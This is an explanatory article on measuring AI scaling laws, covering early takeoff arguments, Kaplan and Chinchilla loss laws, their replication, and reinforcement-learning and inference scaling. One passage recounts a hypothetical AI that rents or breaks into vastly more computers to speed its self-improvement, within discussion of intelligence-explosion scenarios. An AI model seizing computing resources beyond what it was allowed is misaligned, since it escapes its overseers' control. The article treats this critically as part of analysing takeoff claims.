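# Measuring AI scaling laws, emergent capabilities and feedback loops, and what the measurements say about the urgency of governance

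## What was claimed in the mid-2010s and what makes such a claim testable

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources that went into it, chiefly the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have forecast it from the smaller models' results. A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs later become inputs to that system or its successor. These subjects matter to governments because rules take years to write, and the people who write them want to know how fast AI will change in the meantime and how much warning they will get.

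In the mid-2010s people held strong views on these subjects but had very little data, and much of the argument concerned machines that nobody had built. Most of the measurements made since then are of large language models, which did not yet exist in anything like their present form. The measurements are hard to understand without some idea of how developers make these models.

### How developers train and use a language model

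A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the parameters start out random and nobody sets them by hand. Programmers specify the procedure that adjusts them, and then have to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

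The first and longest stage is pretraining. The model reads a stretch of text from a very large collection and gives its probabilities for the next token; the procedure then nudges the parameters in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. The quantity that pretraining minimises is the loss, the model's average prediction error:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

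Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position $i$. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability is one half, and zero if it is one. Researchers usually report the loss on text kept out of training, because a model could have memorised the text it was trained on.

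Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

After pretraining, developers usually use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards the attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings, a second model that imitates such ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Prediction error on ordinary text is a poor measure of this stage because the aim is no longer to imitate text.

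Researchers test a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on how the questions are asked as well as on the model. For example, CSET notes that telling a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics with no further training. CSET also points out that a test can generally show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one.

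Deployment is the release of a model to users. The model's parameters normally stay fixed after that, but people publish text it wrote and rate its answers, and developers may collect both for the next round of training.

### Three claims and their authors

The claim of steady gains was the closest to working practice. In 2012 a large neural network running on graphics processors won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many engineers came to expect that more data and computation would keep improving results, though they could rarely say at what rate. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a pessimistic answer without endorsing it. On this view, for most interesting tasks in computer science, each equal step in performance requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor,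 so performance grows as the logarithm of compute. In an earlier blog post, *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that gets ten times faster at finding improvements when it has 10,000 times the computing power. If that ratio held throughout, it would be a power law, with performance growing as the fourth root of compute.

Both curves can be called "steady", but they predict very different gains. If compute grows 10,000-fold three times, the power law gives a thousandfold gain, while a logarithmic law that adds one point for every tenfold increase gives twelve points.

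The claim that abilities would appear suddenly was more speculative. Its fullest statement before the mid-2010s came from a 2008 online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one post, *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky offered the difference between humans and chimpanzees as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold. By his figure, the two species share 95% of their DNA, and their brains have a similar gross anatomy, yet only humans build cities. The argument is weak, as Yudkowsky admitted. The two lines separated long enough ago for many gradual changes to add up, and evolution may be no guide to what engineers do.

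He also described a way for a jump to happen without a missing ingredient. Suppose an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. If it then rents or breaks into vastly more computers, its progress becomes fast without any new idea. A reader of Bostrom's later book, commenting under *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group post, pointed out a weakness in this kind of story. The jump requires extra hardware that nobody has used yet, but if that hardware is cheap and useful, the developers will probably have used it already on the way to a machine that capable.

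The oldest claim is that AI may speed up its own development. The statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965). He opened by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Hanson, summarising Yudkowsky's version in 2008, added the premise that a mind that can rewrite its own code improves faster the smarter it gets, and that whatever grows faster wins in the end, however far behind it starts.

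Hanson doubted it and cited a historical case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse, proposed that a team should build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat the process. He had the insight early and a skilled team to carry it out. The team gave a celebrated demonstration in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and a small group cannot supply them however well its tools help it build better ones.

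Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the self-improvement claim into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence $I$ changes equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 6*, the step from human level to superintelligence might take decades or centuries (a slow takeoff), months or years (a moderate one), or minutes to days (a fast one), depending on how the two develop.

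Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked out how much depends on the denominator. Let outsiders contribute a constant effort $\beta$ and let the system contribute in proportion to its own intelligence, so that $O = \alpha I + \beta$. If recalcitrance is a constant $k$, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in a straight line with intelligence, the equation becomes

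$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

and the rate of growth settles towards the constant $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. Intelligence then rises in a straight line and nothing explodes. Recalcitrance could well rise in this way if a system makes the easy discoveries first and has to search longer for each of the rest.

Software companies already had a far more ordinary feedback loop. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that a model in use may influence the selection of its own future training data. They called a loop hidden when two systems affect each other only through the outside world. For example, one program might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. A change to either program alters what visitors click on, and therefore what the other program learns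 from. Such a loop doesn't involve superintelligence, but it is real and an engineer could in principle measure it.

### What was missing

Above all, there was no agreed quantity to measure. This problem came up almost at once in the 2008 debate. Hanson started from Yudkowsky's view that the greatest accelerations come from changes to the process of improvement itself. He derived from it the prediction that the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, whereas he estimated that the three accelerations were of similar size. Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought to derive that kind of prediction, and asked, "What is this 'capability growth rate' of which you speak, Robin?" The question was reasonable. A new breed of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may leave fewer wolves alive, so a count of wolves is a bad measure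 of how good evolution has become at designing them. But Hanson also reasonably answered that without some data to connect the theory to, he could not see where the confidence came from.

*Hard Takeoff* has the same gap, since it models growth with a rate, $m$, that it does not estimate. Yudkowsky compared ordinary progress to the simple return on a bond, $y = mt$, and self-improvement to reinvesting the return, $dy/dt = my$, which gives compound growth, $y = e^{mt}$. He expected self-improvement either to peter out or to run away, because a smooth middle course would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right shape. One reader observed that $m$ can take any value and that no line divides fast from slow, and asked, "Why not estimate m?" Another argued that someone who declines to make quantitative predictions cannot rule out six months in favour of a day. Yudkowsky answered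 that one can judge a keyhole to be small without being able to plot the path of something that might pass through it. That is fair up to a point, but judging the keyhole to be small requires knowing the range of likely values of $m$, which nobody had measured.

Bostrom's ratio did not provide a testable claim because, as Benthall objected, the book gives no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. A commenter under *Superintelligence 6* asked in what sense a computer with twice the power is twice as smart. It can extract twice as many square roots in an hour, but it may forecast the weather only a few days further ahead. Benthall narrowed the subject to prediction, which statisticians know how to score. An agent can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. He argued that an agent working on itself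 alone soon reaches a limit on how accurately and quickly it can calculate, cannot intelligently improve its starting assumptions, and has to get data from the outside world. This is an argument against a machine becoming superintelligent by thinking in isolation. It is much weaker against a company that buys chips and data every year, so Benthall turned to how fast the cost of those things rises.

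By 2013, Yudkowsky had used the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to show what a measured version of the claim would look like. The physicist Enrico Fermi knew that the outcome depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi had calculated at which layer of uranium bricks the pile would cross that line. He had a control rod drawn out step by step, watched the neutron count level off each time, and announced before the last pull that this time it would not. With $k$ at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down. Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by the same number, with a fizzle below one, something like ordinary economic growth slightly above it, and an explosion far above it. He could not say which opinion was right,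 because no instrument measured $k$ for AI.

Researchers also lacked a series of comparable models. A chess program, a speech recogniser and an image classifier of 2014 differed in design, data and what counted as a good score, so a line through their results would have reflected all of those differences. A proper series varies the size of the model and holds the recipe constant. Researchers published the first well-known curves of that kind only later in the decade.

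Outsiders also had no access to systems in use. The loops that Sculley and colleagues described run inside companies, and measuring one requires seeing the logs or switching the loop off for some users. This gap has narrowed least. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field's most neglected area was measuring self-improvement well enough for governance. The survey could cover the leading companies' practice only through what those companies choose to publish.

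For each claim there is now at least a candidate quantity.

| Claim | Quantity now used to test it |
|---|---|
| More data and compute bring steady gains | Loss on text kept out of training, as a function of parameters, tokens and training compute |
| Abilities may arrive suddenly | The gap between the benchmark score that smaller models led researchers to expect and the score that a larger model gets |
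| AI may speed up its own development | Uplift, the factor by which AI use raises a researcher's productivity, and elasticity, the percentage rise in research output from one per cent more of a single input |
| A system in use may change its own later training data | The difference between a successor that learns from data its predecessor influenced and one that does not |

### Four tests of rising strength

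Stating a quantity makes a claim testable, but tests differ considerably in what they can rule out. In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve for the returns on investment and say which observations would refute it. Such a curve can be tested against evidence in four ways.

The weakest evidence is a fit to past data. Suppose a benchmark score rose from 2% to 4% to 8% in three successive years. A formula that doubles the score every year passes through every point, but an S-shaped curve that flattens out below 40% also passes close to them. Three years later, the doubling formula gives 64% and the S-curve still gives less than 40%, and the three original points cannot show which is right. A fit shows only that a formula is consistent with the data, and almost any formula with enough adjustable constants can be made to fit.

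Predicting held-out data is harder. Suppose a laboratory has trained ten models of increasing size. An analyst fits a curve to the seven smallest, uses it to predict the loss of the three largest, and only then looks at their actual losses. A close match is real evidence that the formula extends beyond the points used to fit it. But because the actual losses already exist, an analyst can try twenty formulas and report the one that best predicts the three large models. That analyst has in effect fitted the formula to those models too, perhaps without noticing.

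Registering a prediction before the event removes that opportunity. For example, before a company trains a model with a hundred times the compute of its last one, a forecaster could publish a statement that the new model will solve between 55% and 65% of a named set of 500 problems when prompted in a stated way, and that any other result counts as a failure. The width of the range matters because a forecast of 5% to 95% would almost never miss. "AI go FOOM", the slogan of *Hard Takeoff*, was on record in 2008 but gave no date or unit, so it is difficult to say what would have counted against it. For the claim that abilities appear suddenly, a careful forecast that misses badly is supporting evidence, because it suggests the ability was unpredictable, at least by that method.

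A forecast can be right for the wrong reason. Compute, staff, money and the quality of AI tools have tended to rise together, so a forecaster may credit one of them for an effect of the others. An intervention tests the supposed cause by changing it and leaving the rest alone. For example, a software company could list 200 programming jobs and toss a coin for each to decide whether the programmer may use AI. If the jobs with AI took two thirds as long on average as the others, then AI caused the saving, apart from any part of the difference due to chance.

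An intervention is the strongest test of a cause, but its result holds only for the jobs, AI and month tested. One randomized experiment cannot show whether the saved hours lead to a better AI, which then saves more hours. Testing that requires repeating the experiment as the AI changes and extrapolating from the results, which brings back all the difficulties of fitting a curve.

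## Scaling laws for training loss and for reinforcement learning

Of the three claims from the mid-2010s, the claim of steady gains was the first that researchers turned into a measured curve. The curve is a power law. A quantity $y$ follows a power law in $x$ when

$$y = a x^{b}$$

for two constants, $a$ and the exponent $b$. Multiplying $x$ by some factor then changes $y$ in the same proportion wherever one starts. If $b$ is −0.5, for example, four times as much $x$ halves $y$, and four times as much again halves it again. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

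$$\log y = \log a + b\log x$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $b$. Researchers therefore plot such data on logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, and read the exponent off the slope. The method has a weakness, since almost any smooth curve looks straight if the plot covers a short enough stretch of it. A line that holds over a thousandfold range is much better evidence than one that holds over a threefold range.

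### The first curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows in four fields. They trained models on 0.1% of a dataset, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, searching for the best model size at each step and measuring its error on data kept out of training. The project used about 50 years of processor time. In every field, once a model had enough data to do better than guessing, its error followed a power law.

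| Task | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error, if the line continues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | about 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.0656 | about 39,000 times |

Theorists had mostly derived exponents of −0.5 or −1, so error fell much more slowly in practice than theory predicted, especially for language. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to eventually flatten at a level of error that no model can avoid, for instance because some test answers are wrong, but none of their real applications had reached that level.

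They also found that better designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of network for predicting words had nearly the same exponent, and a change of training procedure cut the error of the character models by about 5% at every dataset size. When their language models began to drift above the line, they took this as a sign of bad settings, and better settings usually closed much of the gap. That is sensible engineering, but it means the power law describes training runs that went well, and a run that misses the line can always be blamed on its settings.

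In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI extended the measurement to the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When nothing else limited a model, its loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (exponent −0.076), the number of tokens (−0.095) and training compute (−0.050). Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape hardly mattered, and a fortyfold change in its width-to-depth ratio made only a slight difference.

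The finding with the largest practical effect was about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the amount of text only as compute to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. Developers of large models over the next two years appear to have agreed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

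### How to split a training budget

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave an exponent of 0.50 for model size. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the size with the lowest loss, which gave an exponent of 0.49. Both of these estimates imply that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion.

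The third way was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because several next words are often reasonable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size. The third is the extra loss from training it on limited text for a limited number of steps.

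The best split follows from this formula and the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, or $C = 6ND$. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition with which the model makes its prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameters. Substituting $D = C/6N$ leaves a formula in $N$ alone:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

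A larger model makes the second term smaller and the third term larger, because there is less compute left for reading text. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to $N$ is zero. Setting it to zero and multiplying through by $N$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In words, the split is best when one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

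$$N_{opt} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{opt} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both $N$ and $D$ grow as the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the prediction on a model they had not yet trained. Gopher's compute budget was about 190 times the largest of their nine, and they predicted that, for the same compute, a model a quarter of Gopher's size trained on four times the text would do better. They built that model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and by more than seven points on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. A successful prediction is much stronger evidence than a good fit, but comparing two models can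 only confirm that Gopher was too large for its data, not whether the exponent is 0.46 or 0.50.

### The replication

The third method gave a different result from the other two. Its exponent was 0.46, and its best model for Gopher's budget had 40 billion parameters, whereas Chinchilla had 70 billion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to reproduce this result in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then fitted the same formula to these points.

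| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at about Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit's estimates of $E$ and $\beta$ differ significantly from the original values. If the original values were right, a difference as large as the one for $E$ would arise by chance about three times in a million, and one as large as that for $\beta$ about once in ten thousand. The table also shows large differences in $A$, $B$ and $\alpha$, especially $B$, but those estimates are too imprecise to rule out the original values.

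Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ to 0.28 in the text of their paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The early stop explains why they reported such a narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. They would have needed about 600,000 training runs to estimate it that precisely.

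Reading the loss from a chart's colours is accurate only to about 0.01, but the original team's confirmation removes most of the doubt. The correction also strengthens the main result, because all three methods now agree that model size and training data should grow at roughly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that about the same ratio is nearly optimal on a different collection of text. Better text may call for fewer tokens per parameter, though, according to work that Besiroglu and colleagues cite.

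The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less per use, so a company that expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests.

### The formula with Chinchilla's numbers

Training Chinchilla took about $6 \times 70\text{ billion} \times 1.4\text{ trillion} = 5.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. With the refitted constants, its predicted loss is

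$$1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

The formula for the best split gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens at this budget, so Chinchilla was almost exactly the right size. A model four times as large, trained on a quarter of the text for the same compute, would have a loss of 1.992. That is only slightly higher than Chinchilla's loss, but a run with the best split could reach it with a little over half the compute.

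Ten times the compute, if well split, would lower the loss from 1.974 to 1.921. The geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token would rise from 13.9% to 14.6%. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above $E$, so the first would lower the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035. The pessimists whom Yudkowsky described in 2013 expected each equal multiplication of compute to improve performance by the same amount. Measured in loss, the improvements shrink, although equal reductions in loss are not necessarily equally valuable.

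The example also shows why the error in the original constants matters. They predict a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla, the same loss the refit predicts for a model with ten times the compute. Once the rounding is undone, both sets of constants fit the smaller models well enough that the difference is hard to see on a chart.

### Why the first exponent was too high

Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50 cannot both be right for large models. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been at the end of a shorter run in which the learning rate had been fully reduced.

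*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a better explanation in how the two teams counted parameters. A language model begins with an embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding out of their parameter count because this gave cleaner curves, but many of their models were tiny, and in a tiny model the embedding is a large share of the total. By the formula that Pearce and Song fitted, a model with one million other parameters has about 4.7 million in its embedding. Multiplying the other parameters by eight only triples the total. Leaving out the embedding therefore makes the best model size appear to grow much faster than it does. At a billion parameters, the embedding is under 5% of the total, so leaving it out hardly matters.

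They checked this in two ways. First, they used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate models in Kaplan's range of sizes, leaving out the embedding parameters. This gave an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to the 0.73 they were trying to explain. Second, they trained five very small models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

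The same experiment gave little support to the learning-rate explanation, which predicts that switching from Kaplan's schedule to Chinchilla's would lower the exponent. Instead, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The models were very small, and the simulation assumes that Chinchilla's formula holds at sizes far below those it was fitted to. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes Kaplan's result to readings taken early in training. But Pearce and Song changed one thing at a time and found that the exponent depended mainly on how parameters were counted. The industry had built its largest models partly on Kaplan's exponent, which came from fitting a straight line to part of a curve.

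### Predictions outside the fitted range

Chinchilla's formula has a built-in assumption that may cause the same trouble again. Since it adds a term for size and a term for data, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on 404 finished training runs and found that larger models gain more from extra text. Their formula allows for it by raising the sum of the two terms to a power $k$, which is one more constant to fit:

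$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is Chinchilla's formula. They fitted both formulas without the largest models, then compared the predicted losses for those models with the real ones. On the three largest sizes among the 404 runs, the average error fell from 1.48% with Chinchilla's formula to 0.47% with the new one. On a second set of 134 runs of their own, it fell from 0.83% to 0.39%.

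Results were mixed for runs beyond the fitted range in both size and data. The error fell from 5.17% to 0.70% on their own set, which had only three such runs, but only from 2.46% to 2.31% on the other, which had seven. At a loss near 2, an error of 2.3% is about 0.05, nearly as much as ten times the compute would reduce the loss at Chinchilla's scale.

These are proper held-out tests, and the new formula did better in all of them. But Videau and colleagues chose it after studying the shape of the loss on the 404 runs, so the second set is the fairer test. They also report that the two formulas give increasingly different estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter as scale increases, with a hundredfold difference at the scale of the largest current models. The rule of 20 therefore has good support near Chinchilla's size and much less at larger sizes.

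Theory does not help researchers choose between formulas. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that it is still unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law. Researchers expect the curve to continue because it has held so far.

### What the loss leaves out

A loss law predicts how much training loss falls as parameters, text and compute increase, if the rest of the training recipe stays the same. When the kind of text, the network or the training procedure changes, researchers have to refit the constants. The law therefore doesn't account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, one of the main sources of progress, in which better recipes reach the same capability with less compute.

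Training loss doesn't measure how useful a model is. Because the loss is an average, predicting the comma in a sentence counts as much as predicting the result of a calculation. The refitted constants give a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored seven points higher on an exam benchmark, which no one could have predicted from those losses alone. Forecasting task scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, requires a separate fit to scores on the task. The constant $E$ is the lowest loss a model can reach when predicting what people will write next. It doesn't limit what a machine can do, since a machine may solve a problem that the writers of its training text could not.

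The scaling law relates training loss to compute, so it doesn't predict how dangerous a model will be. A low loss on chemistry papers means that a model predicts chemistry papers well. Whether it would help a stranger make a poison depends on its later training, the tools it can use and the company's safeguards, none of which appear in the formula. The law also doesn't predict when a given loss will be reached, because how soon anyone has ten times the compute depends on chip factories, power stations and investors.

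### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is scored by the share of problems a model solves, which is closer to a measure of usefulness than training loss is. Until recently, it was a small part of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 100,000 processor-hours on it for one of its first reasoning models, 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. Other developers then increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning about tenfold from one model to the next, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), which sought a scaling law for this stage as well.

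A share of problems solved cannot go above one, so they used an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, in the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{s}}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. The ceiling $R_{max}$ is the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. The midpoint $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. The steepness $s$ sets how quickly the pass rate rises around the midpoint. With a steepness of 1.7, for example, a model has made 9% of its gain at a quarter of the midpoint compute and 91% at four times the midpoint compute. With a steepness of 1, those figures would be 20% and 80%.

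In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 processor-hours. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted a curve to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 hours, and estimated that the pass rate would level off at 0.645. The second half of the run followed the extrapolated curve closely, and a new fit to the whole run raised the estimate to 0.655. That difference is within the variation of up to about 0.02 that they had found across three separate runs of a smaller experiment.

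The estimated ceiling depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same first half of the data gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting that fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500 lowered the ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid's ceiling stayed at 0.645. This stability is a good reason to prefer the sigmoid, but Khatri and colleagues argue for it partly from the same run, which makes the successful prediction somewhat less impressive. Their prediction also covered a doubling of compute, whereas Chinchilla's test went to almost two hundred times the largest fixed budget.

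The ceiling is specific to one model, one set of problems and one recipe, and small technical changes moved it. More precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem, up from 14,000, slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the eight-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Like the lines of 2017, a law of this kind describes only the runs that work, and some recipes had no useful curve. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours.

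Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, asked whether the sigmoid is even the right shape. Other developers, Meta among them, had reported gains that rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\log(C/C_{ref})$$

where $b$ is the slope and $C_{ref}$ a reference level of compute. A straight line has no ceiling, so it must fail eventually, but a model may be a long way from that point. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some programming, and fitted both curves to each run. Over those 200 steps the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Then they continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained on mathematics alone kept closer to the straight line. The other began to level off, and there the sigmoid did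 better while the straight line predicted too much.

Nobody could have told from the first 200 steps which of the two models was about to slow down. The benchmark score that might be doubling every year or might be about to flatten presents the same difficulty, but this example uses real data. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to problems of the kind the model practised on and mostly left other kinds aside. Cheng and colleagues also extrapolated scores in programming and planning, and those predictions were less reliable than the ones in mathematics.

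### Compute spent at inference

Developers can also use more compute during inference, when the finished model is in use. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, as in the experiment with 32,000 tokens, or it can try the same problem many times. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of repeated tries by collecting 1,024 answers to each problem and counting the problem as solved if any of the first $N$ was right. The table gives the percentage solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

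| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, before | 15.7 | 32.3 | 51.4 | 66.1 | 75.9 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024, after | 33.5 | 54.2 | 67.2 | 74.2 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet, before | 3.8 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 25.2 | 30.1 | 34.0 |
| BoxNet, after | 9.9 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 33.9 | 40.5 | 51.0 |

On AIME, each fourfold increase in attempts gave the untrained model another 10 to 19 points, again close to a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The gains would have come much faster if all the problems had been equally hard. With a 15.7% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, the model would have solved 93% of them within 16 attempts, but it solved 51%. The gains were slower because the model almost never solves some of the problems, and those use up the compute.

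After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model solved about as many problems on its first attempt as it had in four attempts before the training. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model without reinforcement learning did better on AIME, but by only two problems out of 30, and it stayed well behind on BoxNet. Whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't have solved through repeated attempts seems to depend on the problems.

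Solving a problem once in 1,024 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt was right, such as a programmer with a good set of tests or a mathematician with a program that checks proofs. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, the untrained model answered every question correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, but blind guessing would almost certainly have done the same.

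## Predicting task scores from training loss

A developer who can forecast a large model's loss still doesn't know how many programming problems the model will solve. Researchers call a task downstream when they score it separately from the training loss. A downstream scaling law is a formula for forecasting that score from a model's size, data, compute or loss. These forecasts have been less reliable than forecasts of the loss.

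### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The developer trains a series of small models, fits a scaling law to their losses, and uses it to predict the loss of the planned model. The developer also tests the small models on the task, fits a curve of score against loss, and reads off the score at the predicted loss. A common choice for the curve of scores is the logistic curve, the same S-shape that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, with loss in place of the logarithm of compute:

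$$S(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{s(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $a + b$ the ceiling, $L_0$ the midpoint and $s$ the steepness.

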